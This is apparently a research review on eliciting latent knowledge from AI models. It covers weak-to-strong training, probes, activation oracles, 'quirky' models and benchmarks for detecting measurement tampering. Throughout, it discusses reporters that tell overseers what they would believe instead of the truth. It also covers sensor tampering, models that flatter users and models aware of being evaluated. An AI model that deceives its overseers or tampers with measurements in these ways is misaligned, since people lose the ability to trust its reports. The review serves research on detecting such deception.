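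Most methods did worse on mathematics problems when the prompt included a character's opinion, and other distracting features also caused errors. In a dataset of news-site comments, the question was whether a comment was sexually explicit. For every method except the repeated prompting, the answers matched the toxicity labels about as well as the explicitness labels, or better. The methods found a prominent feature in the model, and the wording of the question often had little influence on which one.

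For ELK, what people believe could be a feature of this kind. If the model represents "a viewer would think the diamond is safe" more prominently than "the diamond is safe", a method that selects the most prominent yes-or-no feature will select the human simulator.

The effects of imbalance were less regular. Canavan and colleagues varied the proportion of correct solutions in a training set of school mathematics problems from 0 to 100 percent. CCS and a method based on principal components (the directions in which the activations vary most) both did significantly worse when all the solutions were correct than with a balanced set. When all were incorrect, both methods did about as well as with a balanced set, or better.

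That second result is surprising because of how the methods prepare the data. They add "true" to one copy of each problem and "false" to another, then subtract each group's average activation to remove the effect of the added word. If every solution is incorrect, every copy ending in "true" makes a false claim and every copy ending in "false" makes a true one, so subtracting the averages should also remove the difference between true and false claims. Canavan and colleagues don't explain why the methods still worked.

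In a more realistic test, the methods had to tell safe sequences of computer commands from malicious ones after training on data that was 50, 99 or 100 percent safe. When the data was 99 or 100 percent safe, only the easy-to-hard probe ranked a safe sequence above a malicious one more than 75 percent of the time, and only on the larger of two models. That probe had an advantage because it never used the unbalanced data. Even these figures may be too high. In 58 percent of the safe sequences, a weaker model had written at least one of the steps, while none of the malicious sequences contained such a step. A probe could have detected who wrote the commands rather than whether they were safe.

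To test questions without answers, Canavan and colleagues mixed mathematics problems with political claims, such as that the law should treat the right to bear arms as fundamental. A good method would give extreme scores to the mathematics and middling scores to the politics. If $G$ is the set of scores on mathematics, $P$ the set on politics, and $\mu_G$ and $\mu_P$ their averages, the measure is

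$$
\text{relative confidence} = \frac{\tfrac{1}{2}\text{Var}(G)}{\tfrac{1}{2}\text{Var}(G) + \tfrac{1}{2}\text{Var}(P) + \tfrac{1}{4}(\mu_G - \mu_P)^2}
$$

This measure is 50 percent when the two sets have the same average and the same variance. It rises to 80 percent if the variance on politics falls to a quarter of the variance on mathematics. No method without correct labels for the task reached 60 percent, although some ranked a correct mathematics solution above an incorrect one more than 80 percent of the time. Some methods scored badly because they separated the mathematics from the politics. This would be less of a problem if the questions were more similar.

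ARC's version of ELK leaves out questions that have no clear answer, so overconfidence about politics wouldn't count as a failure. Overconfidence about the vault would still be a problem, because if a reporter's answers are equally confident whether or not the predictor has inferred what happened, the owner can't tell an informed "yes" from a guess.

The combined methods and the ensembles helped in some cases, but none worked reliably. None of them was weak-to-strong training, though Canavan and colleagues note that weak-to-strong training uses confidence losses similar to some of the techniques they tested. Weak labels might reduce the problem of distracting features, because a student that judged statements by their politics would disagree with a supervisor that judged them mostly by their accuracy. The labels would help less if the supervisor's mistakes followed the distracting feature,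 as human supervisors' mistakes do when that feature is what people believe. Weak-to-strong fine-tuning on these datasets would be a fairly easy way to test whether weak labels help.

### Knowledge that is already in the training text

Pretraining leakage, the students' earlier exposure to similar questions in text, also makes benchmark answers easier to elicit. Questions like those in SciQ appear on forums and elsewhere, often followed by a correct answer, so a model that has learned to continue such text has already been trained to give the answer in words. The predictor has to work out what a new plan will do in the vault, because no text describes it, and may never have put anything similar into words.

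Chess is an intermediate case. The pretraining data included games in standard notation by players rated 1800 or higher, but these players did not always make the best move, which the puzzles require. The students had therefore been trained on the format and many good moves, but not on systematic answers to the kind of question in the puzzles.

The experiment with AlexNet and the DINO models avoids pretraining leakage because the DINO models had learned without labels. It used images from ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 categories. Burns and colleagues trained the student probes on 40,000 of these images and tested them on another 10,000.

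| DINO model | AlexNet's accuracy | Student's accuracy | Strong ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 56.6% | 60.7% | 63.7% | 57.8% |
| ViT-B/8 | 56.6% | 64.2% | 74.9% | 41.5% |

This is good evidence that weak labels can bring out knowledge that a model acquired without labels. It also shows that the effect extends beyond language and beyond questions with two possible answers. The better of the two models produced the better student, but that student recovered a smaller part of the gap and was still 10.7 points below the ceiling. Two models of different designs aren't enough to establish a trend. The ceiling is also limited, because 40,000 images provide only about 40 labelled examples per category.

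The experiment removes the advantage of having seen answers in text, but the questions are still easy in another way, because people invented ImageNet's categories for things they can see in a photograph. The DINO models learned features that correspond to dogs and teapots without being given the names, which is quite different from representing a fact that nobody could confirm by looking at the picture.

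### When the predictor uses different concepts

A predictor might know everything relevant about the diamond without having any concept of a diamond. An ontology is the set of concepts that a person or model uses to represent the world, and an ontology mismatch is a difference between the predictor's concepts and ours. Christiano and colleagues give the example of people who think about solid objects and an AI that represents atoms. An AI's concepts can also be coarser than ours, as when it predicts society from large-scale patterns without representing what any individual believes. The researchers worry most about messier cases, in which the model's internal structure matches nothing people would recognize as a concept.

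Their example of a chair shows what a good translation would do. An AI might represent the world as physical fields in which nothing stays the same from one minute to the next. If someone asks it whether this is the chair they were sitting on a minute ago, it should say yes if the chair looks the same for the usual reason, and no if somebody secretly replaced it with a copy. The AI has to find, in its own terms, the difference that the question is about.

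Sometimes the human concept is partly wrong. Suppose people believe that flu comes from bad air, or miasma, while the AI's model includes viruses. If ten guests catch flu at a party, the AI should say that there was miasma, since the word refers to whatever causes such outbreaks. If the guests were poisoned instead, it should say there was none, even though people would infer that there was. Christiano and colleagues wouldn't count a wrong answer here as a clear failure, because the idea of miasma is too vague. They argue that a translation has to follow what the human concept tracks in the world, which can differ from what people would conclude.

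A mismatch also makes the human simulator more likely. Translating from fields to atoms, then to molecules, objects and people, could require a very complicated function. The human simulator needs only a model of how people reason, and the complexity of that model doesn't grow with the predictor. If training favors simpler functions, it will favor the human simulator once the translation becomes complicated enough. Christiano and colleagues say this problem could account for 50 percent or 5 percent of the remaining difficulty of ELK.

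Benchmark labels can't reveal such a mismatch. People wrote the questions in their own terms and chose the labels, so every item is about something people have a concept for and can judge. A language model has also learned to use those concepts to predict human text. Its internal picture of photosynthesis might be quite alien, but it could still answer correctly by predicting what someone would write in a biology textbook. It could therefore get a perfect score on SciQ whether or not there was a good translation from its internal picture into human concepts.

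Burns and colleagues acknowledge that their plan assumes the concepts we care about, such as honesty, will be natural enough to future models for people to elicit them. They also mention alignment researcher John Wentworth's hypothesis that neural networks tend to develop "natural abstractions", which would be easier to elicit. Christiano and colleagues consider such optimism plausible but think that nobody knows enough to be confident. The success of weak labels on existing benchmarks supports the assumption for concepts that are common in human writing, but it provides little evidence about models that learn mainly from cameras, experiments or trial and error.

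### What "latent knowledge" means in the theory of weak-to-strong training

Some theoretical papers say they prove that weak-to-strong training elicits latent knowledge, but they use the term more narrowly than ELK does. *A Transfer Learning Framework for Weak to Strong Generalization* (Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues, 2025) treats the strong model as a mixture of concepts, such as different personas. The supervisor's answers show which concept the trainer wants but contain errors. The knowledge is latent in that the right concept is already in the mixture and only needs to be selected.

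In their main example, Somerstep and colleagues try to make a strong model talk like a pirate. When asked who played Billy the Kid in the film *The Left Handed Gun*, the weak model, Falcon 7B, replies in character but names John Wayne instead of Paul Newman. The researchers prove that in their setting, simply training on such answers gives poor results because it mixes the weak model's errors with the strong model's old behavior. After fine-tuning on Falcon's answers, GPT-3.5 replied in pirate language to a request for words that rhyme with "instruct" but didn't give any, although the original model could answer the question easily.

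Somerstep and colleagues instead put some of the weak answers in the strong model's prompt and have it write new answers to the other questions. GPT-3.5 then infers the style from the examples and supplies its own facts, so the new answer is in pirate language and names Paul Newman. The strong model can then train on these improved answers. The proofs assume that the correct behaviour lies within the mixture, and Somerstep and colleagues say that the problem can't be solved without some such assumption.

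*The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Awano and Suzuki, 2026) makes a similar assumption about small neural networks that learn a reward function. Each task depends on one direction in a space with $d$ dimensions. The strong model has learned in pretraining that the direction lies in a particular subspace with only $s$ dimensions, and the weak labels help it find the direction within that subspace. Awano and Suzuki prove that this takes on the order of $s^{3/2}$ examples, ignoring logarithmic factors. With $d = 10{,}000$ and $s = 100$, that is about 1,000 examples, fewer than the number of dimensions in the whole space.

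They also prove that the student keeps what it knew about other tasks if those tasks have enough of the network's neurons, whereas ordinary fine-tuning can destroy that knowledge. But on the target task, they only guarantee that the student's error falls to about the supervisor's level, so the theorem doesn't show that the student will find the direction more accurately than its supervisor. Their experiments use synthetic data.

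Both papers help explain why a few flawed labels can be enough when the strong model already contains the right concept. Neither addresses a predictor that represents the relevant facts in different terms, or a rival concept, such as "what a person would say", that fits correct labels equally well. In Somerstep and colleagues' mixture, that rival would be another component, and correct labels from easy cases wouldn't favour either concept.

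### "Is this statement true?" as a classification task

ELK is arguably a classification problem too. The vault's owner wants a yes or no answer to "Is the diamond on its pedestal?", and Burns and colleagues list "is a given natural language statement true or false?" among the things they hope to elicit from superhuman models. Christiano and colleagues consider training a separate reporter for a single precise question. If weak-to-strong training can produce a good classifier for true statements, it would seem able to produce a good reporter.

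The reply is right about the format, since a yes-or-no answer would be enough to reject a bad plan and ELK doesn't require the reporter to give longer answers. Rewarding true answers is also a reasonable way to reward honest ones when the model knows the truth, as Friedl and colleagues proved for sufficiently capable and well-informed agents. So existing benchmarks can't be faulted for using two labels.

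A classifier trained on statements that people can check can learn a concept other than "true", such as "widely accepted" or "would convince an expert". These concepts give the same answers as "true" on nearly every item in a benchmark, but a different answer about a fake diamond that nobody can distinguish from the real one. Calling the output "true" doesn't determine which concept the classifier has learned.

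A classification task could come closer to ELK if the experimenter had evidence of what the model knows apart from its answer. Suppose a model reads a program and a description of what the program should do. The experimenter asks what the program will print for a certain input and, separately, whether the program matches its description. If the model correctly predicts an output that plainly contradicts the description, but then says the program is correct, it probably had the information to reject that answer. Scoring the model only on programs whose output it predicts correctly would leave out most of the mistakes that come from ignorance, which an ordinary accuracy score includes.

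## One fine-tuned model, or a predictor with a separate reporter

In the program example, a model's answer to one question is evidence of the knowledge it had when it answered another. ELK gets this kind of evidence by separating the predictor from the reporter. The predictor's forecasts show what it has computed, and the reporter answers questions about that computation. Standard weak-to-strong training fine-tunes the whole network, so it changes the model being questioned along with its answers.

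Suppose the vault's owner trains ten reporters in different ways on one fixed predictor. All ten answer questions about the same forecast, so if nine answer that the diamond is safe and one answers that a robber took it, they can't all be honest. In practice, Christiano and colleagues would train a variety of reporters and treat a plan as suspect if any of them reported tampering, because a reporter that does well in training and then fails has most likely failed by answering as a person would. Ten fine-tuned students are ten different networks, so if they disagree about a science question, each may still be reporting exactly what it has come to represent.

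Researchers can also record which parts of the predictor's state a separate reporter reads, withhold some of them, and measure how much computation the reporter does afterwards. Training can then penalize how the reporter reaches its answers, which matters because the direct translator and the human simulator give the same answers in training. A fine-tuned student works out an answer and reports it in the same layers, with no boundary between the two steps.

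### What fine-tuning does to the model in question

Fine-tuning on weak labels can damage what a model knows instead of just hiding it. ARC's problem statement limits such damage by requiring the modified model to do its original job about as well as before. A predictor that had lost track of the robber would make measurably worse forecasts.

The student no longer predicts text on the language tasks, because Burns and colleagues replaced the output layer that did this. An experimenter could easily test how much of the original model remains by putting the old output layer back on the fine-tuned network and measuring how well it predicts text.

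Burns and colleagues tried several ways of limiting how far the student moves from the pretrained model. One was low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. Another was to train a probe first and then the whole network, to avoid damaging what the model had learned in pretraining. Neither improved on plain fine-tuning. With LoRA, the experimenter can recover the original model by removing the added weights, but this doesn't make them a separate reporter, because they act in every layer while the student is computing its answer.

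### A penalty on computation

The human simulator has to work through a person's whole picture of the scene to answer even one question, while the direct translator can look up what the predictor has already computed. Christiano and colleagues therefore consider penalizing the reporter for the computation it uses. Suppose the predictor takes 1,000 units of computation to work out what happened, looking up and translating the result takes 20, and simulating a person's reasoning takes 200.

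| What the penalty counts | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| The reporter's own work | 20 | 200 |
| The reporter's own work, with a far larger predictor | 500 | 200 |
| All the work in a single network | 1,020 | 200 |

In the first row, the penalty favours the direct translator. The second row is ARC's counterexample. If the predictor has 10 trillion variables, answering almost any question might require reading and combining many of them, while a person's mental picture of the scene is no bigger than before.

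The counterexample might not hold, because simulating a person who reasons perfectly could take an enormous amount of computation. Some problems, such as deciphering an encrypted message, can't be solved with any realistic amount. But the human simulator only has to do well on the training questions, and the predictor probably couldn't decipher a message that the simulator can't, so the direct translator would have no advantage there. Christiano and colleagues find this counterexample more hopeful than the earlier ones because they can't rule out a cleverly chosen training set on which the direct translator still takes less computation than the human simulator.

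The third row applies to a single network that answers questions about a text. To answer truthfully, the network has to work out what is true, and the penalty counts the computation this takes. A network that imitates its supervisor can skip that computation, so the penalty that might favour honesty in a separate reporter would favour imitation here. The penalty's effect can't be tested on a standard student, because the student passes every true-or-false item through the same layers and so uses the same amount of computation however it reaches its answer.

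### A penalty on late variables

ARC's second idea is to penalize a reporter for all the computation that went into the variables it reads. This should penalize the human simulator more than the direct translator, because the human simulator needs the footage, which the predictor computes last, after it has worked out what happens in the room. The direct translator needs the variables about the diamond, which come earlier. This penalty has to go together with the one on the reporter's own work, because otherwise the reporter could read only the earliest variables and redo the whole prediction itself.

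In the case of the fake screen that later rips, the direct translator can answer once the predictor has computed that the robber takes the diamond, but the human simulator can't answer until the predictor has computed whether a viewer will ever see a sign of the theft.

The counterexample is a more careful robber, who first rigs the camera so that it will always show the diamond in place, and will steal the diamond only if nobody can find out. Once the predictor has predicted the rigging, it follows that no viewer will believe the diamond was stolen, even if the predictor has not yet determined whether it will be. A reporter could answer "safe" as soon as it can establish either that the diamond will be safe or that people will think so. It could then stop earlier than an honest reporter, which has to establish whether the diamond will actually be safe. If this shortcut ever saves computation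 in training, the penalty may favour it.

A weak-to-strong run can't test this penalty, because the information it is meant to penalize comes before the right answer, not after it. Everything the supervisor uses to judge a SciQ item is in the prompt, so it is available before the student's first layer, while the right answer emerges later, if at all. Penalizing late variables would, if anything, push the student towards its supervisor's answers.

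ARC also considers penalizing reporters that work with many predictors. This penalty makes no sense for a single network, because it requires holding the reporter fixed while the predictor changes. The direct translator works like a dictionary for one particular predictor and would produce nonsense with most others. The human simulator works with many predictors because it only needs to locate a predictor's footage. ARC's counterexample is a human simulator that first checks whether it is attached to the expected predictor and outputs nonsense if it isn't.

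### Reading the state without reporting it

In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered prizes for new approaches. It received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000. *ELK prize results* sorts the main approaches by the counterexamples to them. One group of proposals considers two situations that look identical on camera. In one the diamond is safe, and in the other somebody has hacked the camera and stolen the diamond. The human simulator gives the same answers in both situations, whereas the direct translator's answers differ. Training could therefore reward reporters whose answers change when the predictor's state changes.

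A reporter can earn this reward by using the predictor's state as a random seed. Suppose a person who has seen the footage would put the chance of tampering at 10 percent. The reporter converts the predictor's activations into a number between 0 and 1 and answers "tampered" whenever the number is below 0.1. Its answers then vary with the predictor's state but are unrelated to whether the predictor represents any tampering. The reporter also makes no mistakes in training, because people are certain about those cases and the random number therefore can't change its answers.

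So even a reporter that demonstrably depends on the predictor's state may not report what the state represents. Standard weak-to-strong experiments can't show whether training would produce such a reporter, because they would need pairs of cases that look the same to the supervisor but put the student in different states. In a language benchmark, supervisor and student read the same text, and a given text always puts a given student in the same state.

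Other proposals would let the reporter read only a small, fixed part of the predictor's state. The Alignment Research Center's counterexample is a predictor that keeps a list of claims about the world in some internal language. Where it stores a given fact depends on what else it has worked out and in what order, so a fixed part will often miss the fact the reporter needs. Letting the reporter choose what to read brings back the problem of the careful robber.

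### How separate the two parts have to be

In ARC's baseline, the reporter is a second head on the predictor and shares most of its computation, so the two are less separate than the contrast with weak-to-strong training suggests. Christiano and colleagues add in a note that the model need not consist of distinct parts. Their problem statement allows training prediction and reporting together, or training the predictor first and fine-tuning it afterwards. They also think the problem applies almost word for word to any system that has acquired knowledge by gradient descent, the usual way of training neural networks. On that view, a pretrained language model could be the predictor, and fine-tuning it on weak labels could be one way to train a reporter.

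This objection is right about the architecture. But a shared network is informative when the model keeps making its original predictions and people check them, and a standard run doesn't include this condition. Researchers could restore it by training the student on weak labels and text prediction together. They would then know that the network still did the predictive computation its answers were supposed to draw on, although they would still need some boundary between predicting and reporting to apply the penalties on computation and late variables.

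Christiano and colleagues expect that a reporter trained jointly with the predictor will almost inevitably reuse what the predictor has learned about how people think. This isn't their main worry, because the reporter could learn to simulate people on its own even without that reuse.

### Language models as predictors of human text

That reuse takes hardly any learning with a language model. The vault's predictor forecasts images, so its reporter has to learn to produce words, but a pretrained language model already produces words, and most of its training text came from people. When asked a question in the ordinary way, it predicts what somebody would write next.

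*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) examines how people could use predictive models safely without a solution to ELK. It starts from ARC's predictor, which has to model both the world and the camera because the camera records only part of what happens. A language model's "camera" is the whole process that turns events into training data. People write about some events, some of that writing reaches the internet, and developers collect and filter it.

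On this view, a language model can have a latent world state, much as the vault's predictor does. Hubinger and colleagues find it implausible that large models simulate only the author of a text, because what people write depends heavily on what is happening around them. They expect a model to represent an author's immediate surroundings in more detail than distant events. They also list competing descriptions of language models, including a loose collection of rules of thumb. If that description were right, a reporter would have much less to report.

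Suppose a company's published accounts contain signs of fraud that no reader has noticed. A capable enough model might represent the fraud, because that helps it predict the company's later figures. But if someone asks the model whether the accounts are honest, it may still say they are, because it produces likely text and an analyst at the time would have written that.

Asking for the truth in the prompt doesn't solve this. Hubinger and colleagues point out that a prompt can condition a model on observations, such as a camera showing a diamond, but not directly on facts, such as a diamond being in the vault. The model responds to a request for a correct answer with the kind of text that tends to follow such requests.

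One view counts fine-tuning as another way of conditioning a model. If that is right, the student learns from the weak labels what kind of labeller to predict, and a student that beats its supervisor is predicting a more competent labeller than the one it learned from. This would explain good results on SciQ, where many human authors know the answers, but we would also expect failure on questions that no human author could answer. The account doesn't cover the DINO students, because they were built on models that had never predicted text.

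### Probes on frozen models

The DINO students were probes, and Burns and colleagues also trained probes on language models. Probing is closer to ELK's arrangement than fine-tuning is, because the large model stays fixed. On a subset of the language tasks, they froze both the supervisor and the student, trained a probe on each, and saw broadly the same trends as with fine-tuning. The basic finding, that a student can beat its supervisor, therefore doesn't depend on changing the large network. Because probes were much faster to train, the team also used them to try out ideas, and both the confidence loss and the method of passing labels up through intermediate models first showed promise in these experiments.

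However, these probes read only the model's final activations, just before the output layer. A language model predicts the next word directly from those activations, so they are the latest variables a probe could read and the ones ARC's method would penalize most heavily. A probe there could easily pick up what a person would write.

Burns and colleagues also used probes to measure how accessible the right answers are. A linear probe only takes a weighted sum of the activations, so it does well only if the model represents the answer in a simple form. The figures are averages over a subset of the language tasks.

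| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Probe trained on ground-truth labels, original model | 72% |
| Fine-tuning on weak labels, then a probe trained on ground-truth labels | 78% |
| Fine-tuning on ground-truth labels | 82% |

Fine-tuning on flawed labels made the correct answers easier to read, closing 60 percent of the gap between the first and last rows. The probe in the middle row was noticeably more accurate than the fine-tuned student's own answers. Burns and colleagues relate this to an earlier finding that models trained on biased labels can give very biased answers while still representing the intended concept well.

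The rise from 72 to 78 percent could mean that weak labels uncovered knowledge the model already had. The original model may have represented the answers in earlier layers, or in a form too complicated for a linear probe, and fine-tuning may have made them accessible to the probe. The rise could also mean that the model learned during fine-tuning to make distinctions it didn't make before. The probe's ground-truth labels can't explain the rise by themselves, because the probe on the original model was also trained on ground-truth labels.

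Some fairly simple experiments would help decide between these explanations. Researchers could probe every layer of the original model and try probes that can detect more complicated patterns. If any probe reached 78 percent, the information was there before fine-tuning. If none did, the case for new computation would be stronger, though a better probe might still succeed.

For ELK, the gap between the 78 percent and the student's own accuracy is at least as interesting as the rise, because it suggests that the fine-tuned network contains information missing from its answers. This is the situation ELK is about. But finding that information took ground-truth labels, and the information was in the fine-tuned network, which may differ from the original. If the vault's search procedure still relied on the original predictor, a probe on an altered copy could miss information in the original.

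### Reporters that read another model's activations

A newer kind of reporter leaves the model under study unchanged and answers questions in ordinary language. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, train a copy of a language model to answer questions about the activations of the original, which they call the target. They run the target on some text, record activations from one of its layers, and insert them into the oracle at placeholder positions in a prompt that also contains a question, such as "Is this statement true?" If $\mathbf{h}$ is the oracle's own activation at a placeholder and $\mathbf{v}$ is the recorded one, the oracle continues with

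$$
\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} + \lVert \mathbf{h} \rVert \frac{\mathbf{v}}{\lVert \mathbf{v} \rVert}
$$

This scales the recorded activation to the same length as the oracle's own before adding it. Training adjusts only LoRA weights in the oracle.

The oracle learns from about a million examples. Some are questions about the instructions the target received, such as what tone to adopt. Others are yes-or-no questions about a text. In the rest, the oracle predicts up to 20 tokens (words or word fragments) that come before or after the recorded activations. The researchers know the answers because they have the texts.

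An oracle could do well on much of this by reconstructing the text from the activations and then answering as any reader would. This shortcut, known as text inversion, closely resembles the human simulator, and here too the training labels may not rule it out.

Karvonen and colleagues therefore tested their oracles on information that the text didn't contain. One test used 20 fine-tuned copies of a model, each of which hinted at a secret word without ever stating it. The oracle, trained only on activations from the original model, named the secret word 21 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the best earlier technique for interpreting activations. Unlike ordinary benchmarks, this test also includes models that are in different states after reading the same prompt. An oracle that guessed at random would be right about 5 percent of the time even if it knew the list of 20 words,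 so this one was probably getting information from the activations.

Another test used models fine-tuned on facts about 100 fictional people, such as their favourite foods. The prompt contained only a person's name. Oracles for the open models answered about 14 percent of the questions correctly, and an oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 answered 35 percent. When asked directly, the fine-tuned open models answered more than 80 percent of open-ended questions correctly, although they did little better than chance on yes-or-no versions. An oracle's failure to find a fact is therefore weak evidence that the target model hasn't learned it.

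*When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026), a study of fine-tuned oracles with blind spots for particular concepts, distinguishes what an activation contains from what an oracle can put into words. Likewise, if ELK's reporter doesn't mention tampering, the predictor may have missed it, or the reporter may have failed to translate the predictor's representation of it.

Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, changed the training to make text inversion less useful. They had another language model split a record of the target's written reasoning in two and write a question about the second part. The question was meant to be hard to answer from the text of the first part, but one that might be answerable from the activations for that part. With this and other changes, the chance-adjusted score on their benchmark rose from 0.244 to 0.435.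 The new questions accounted for the largest single improvement.

This is a clever source of labels because the answer comes from what the target goes on to write, so nobody has to judge whether it is true. Its limit for ELK is that it covers only things the target eventually puts into words, while the vault's owner is most concerned about facts that never show up in the predictor's output.

An oracle's performance also depends on how much of the target's state it reads. Bauer and colleagues asked an oracle why a model was about to abandon a line of reasoning. The oracle scored 1.26 out of 5 when given activations from only the last token, and 2.10 when given those from the last 50. The target model scored lower than 2.10 when it answered the same question from the full text. A reporter restricted to a small, fixed part of the state would have missed much of this information, which is consistent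 with ARC's objection to such restrictions.

Oracles are still unreliable. The improved ones frequently invent details, and further training on a set of narrow, difficult tasks never made them better than linear probes. Their errors can also mislead researchers about what the oracles have read. On a test of whether a model was flattering its user, an original oracle answered "no" so often that its accuracy was 50 percent. But when cases were ranked by how strongly it favored "yes" over "no", a case of flattery ranked above a case without it 83 percent of the time.

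The owner of a vault also can't rely on asking an oracle how sure it is. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp, 2026) compared five ways of estimating confidence on the secret-word task, using four oracles. Asking for confidence as a number gave no useful signal with any of them. The best results came from having the oracle score each word on a list of possible answers. Without a list, agreement among 20 sampled answers gave the best-calibrated confidence, but tuning this method required five secret words that the researchers already knew.

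Researchers could use these oracles to try some of ARC's ideas on real networks. Because the target stays fixed, they could penalize the oracle's computation without penalizing the target's, or reward the oracle for sensitivity to the target's state and see whether it starts to answer at random. Testing the penalty on late variables would require a target that forecasts what people will later see, such as a video model.

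The questions would also have to change. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) uses an oracle to ask whether another model believes it is in an evaluation or in deployment. The researchers read activations at three depths and present the two options in both orders, in case the oracle is biased towards the last one. This question is about the target's beliefs, whereas ELK's questions are about the world as the predictor represents it. For both kinds of question, scoring the oracle requires independent evidence of what the target represents, and the most direct way to get it is to train a target whose knowledge the experimenter chooses in advance.

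## Experiments that build the missing features in

Researchers have trained models of this kind since 2023. To test elicitation methods, they have also built other testbeds that copy parts of the vault. The testbeds remove some of the structural differences between weak-to-strong experiments and ELK, but each also adds something artificial that can make a method look better than it is.

### Quirky language models

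In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models to answer correctly when the name "Alice" is in the prompt and to make systematic mistakes when the name is "Bob". In the addition dataset, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so the model calls "12 + 7 = 19" true for Alice and false for Bob, and does the reverse for "12 + 7 = 29". Some of Bob's other rules are closer to mistakes a person might make, such as taking the most populous city in a region to be its capital, or calling a review positive if it contains any of 2,000 positive words. The team produced 96 quirky models from 12 datasets and eight base models of up to 12 billion parameters.

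They then froze each model and trained linear probes on the activations of a single layer. In the test that matters most for ELK, they trained a probe only on the easiest quarter of the questions, with Alice in the prompt, and then had it classify the hardest quarter, with Bob in the prompt. A probe that predicts the model's answer will reproduce Bob's mistakes, while one that tracks the truth will contradict the model on those questions.

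The score is AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random true item above a random false one, so guessing scores 0.5. The best probe scored 0.79 on average, compared with 0.53 for a probe trained on Bob's labels and 0.87 for one trained on correct labels in Alice's contexts. It recovered about 75 percent of the gap between those two. When the name changed but the difficulty didn't, the best method recovered 89 percent. Both percentages use the PGR formula, but the gap is between two probes on one model rather than between a weak supervisor and a strong ceiling.

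Results varied a lot around these averages. The best method recovered 92 percent of the gap on a dataset about which hemisphere a city is in, but only 40 percent on SciQ. Varying the phrasing of the prompts for one model, Mistral 7B, lowered the average PGR across methods from 0.63 to 0.41.

The choice of layer also matters, because probes on later layers sometimes follow the model's output instead of the truth. Mallen and colleagues use the earliest layer that does nearly as well as the best one on Alice's easy questions. The vault's owner could apply this rule, since it requires labels only for easy cases. But the finding that earlier layers are safer came partly from tests scored with the correct answers to Bob's questions.

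Contrast-consistent search, which trains without labels, recovered 54 percent of the gap when trained on Alice's easy questions but only 15 percent when trained on all the questions. This is discouraging because the main appeal of such a method is that it can train on cases nobody can label.

### Whether a quirk resembles withheld knowledge

The quirky models contain information that is missing from their answers. A probe trained on correct labels scored 0.862 on activations from Bob's prompts and 0.867 on activations from Alice's. So after fine-tuning, the truth was almost as easy to read from the activations when the model was about to give a wrong answer as when it was about to give a correct one.

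However, it isn't clear that the model is misreporting anything. In several datasets, the question is what the character thinks, such as whether Bob thinks a city is in the Northern hemisphere. Bob's rule is to say yes if the city lies east of Greenwich. When the rule gives the wrong hemisphere, a model that follows it is still correctly reporting what Bob thinks.

The quirky models were also fine-tuned on correct labels in Alice's contexts, which trained them directly to give the right answers. Mallen and colleagues consider this an advantage because it makes the models more like capable systems with knowledge of the answers. But this training may also have made the truth easier for a linear probe to find than it would be in a predictor without it.

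Another problem is that the probe's training labels rule out the closest counterpart of the human simulator. The table lists three things a probe might track.

| What the probe tracks | Does it fit the labels on Alice's easy questions? | Its answers to Bob's hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| The truth | Yes | Correct |
| The answer the model is about to give | Yes | Bob's |
| Bob's rule, whoever is in the prompt | No | Bob's |

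Bob's rule is often wrong about Alice's easy questions, so it doesn't fit the training labels, whereas the vault's human simulator fits every one. The experiment therefore tests whether a probe tracks the truth or the model's output, and the alternatives for the vault's reporter are different. A stricter version would train the probe only on questions where Alice and Bob agree.

### Detecting that something is wrong

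People might not need a reporter if they could tell when to distrust the model. Mallen and colleagues recorded the outputs of their probes at every layer on Alice's easy questions, fitted a normal distribution to them, and flagged new cases far from its centre. The best versions distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard questions with an average AUROC of 0.95.

Part of that success may have come from detectors noticing the name in the prompt, since every normal example contained "Alice" and every quirky one contained "Bob". Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, replaced the two names with 16 for each type of behaviour and tested the detectors on names they hadn't seen. Detection was then as hard or harder on every dataset except modular addition.

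The best detector, which also had unlabelled examples of the test cases, averaged 0.94 with Mistral 7B but 0.79 with Llama 3.1. With Llama, average scores on every task except arithmetic were below 0.8, and many were close to chance. No detector worked across all the models and tasks. Johnston and colleagues think such detectors may be useful when the stakes are low, but that high-stakes use probably requires better detectors and better ways to evaluate them.

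The detectors also don't show whether an answer is wrong. With Llama, the best one scored 0.81 on questions where Bob's rule gives the right answer and 0.77 on questions where it doesn't, so it was apparently detecting an unusual way of working rather than an error. In the vault, a detector like this might flag a harmless plan just because it was unfamiliar.

### Sensors that can be faked

Quirky models answer questions but don't forecast what any sensor will show. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) had already introduced datasets that require such forecasts. In the dataset closest to the vault example, each item is a short Python program that represents the vault as a list, which starts with a diamond in it. A "protector" and a "robber" change the list, and the program then prints three measurements: the greatest shine of anything in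 the vault, the greatest hardness, and a description of the contents.

The robber might take the diamond and leave a rock that is just as hard, while other code makes the vault always report a diamond's shine and description. All three measurements are then positive even though the diamond is gone. The task is to distinguish such fake positives from real ones.

The training data contains 5,000 trusted programs and 20,000 untrusted ones. The trusted programs use only simple actions that can't fake all the measurements, so people know whether the diamond is there. The untrusted programs include more complicated actions, and a tenth of them are fake positives. For the untrusted programs, the method gets the measurements but isn't told whether the diamond is there. This setup is close to ARC's baseline.

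A language model first learns to predict the measurements, which makes it a predictor in ARC's sense, though a very small one, with 350 million parameters. Most of the methods then train a probe on the model to serve as the reporter. The other three datasets use the same setup.

| Dataset | Outcome in question | Measurements | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | Whether the diamond is still there | Shine, hardness, printed description | Four methods beat the simple baselines |
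| Generated stories | Whether an AI in a story will make its target profit | Bank website, call to the bank, transaction records | The best method beat the baselines but was far from perfect |
| Text properties | Whether a text meets a condition that triggers certain edits | Whether the edited text contains positive emotions, predictions and a film reference | The best method beat the baselines but fell well short of training on the truth |
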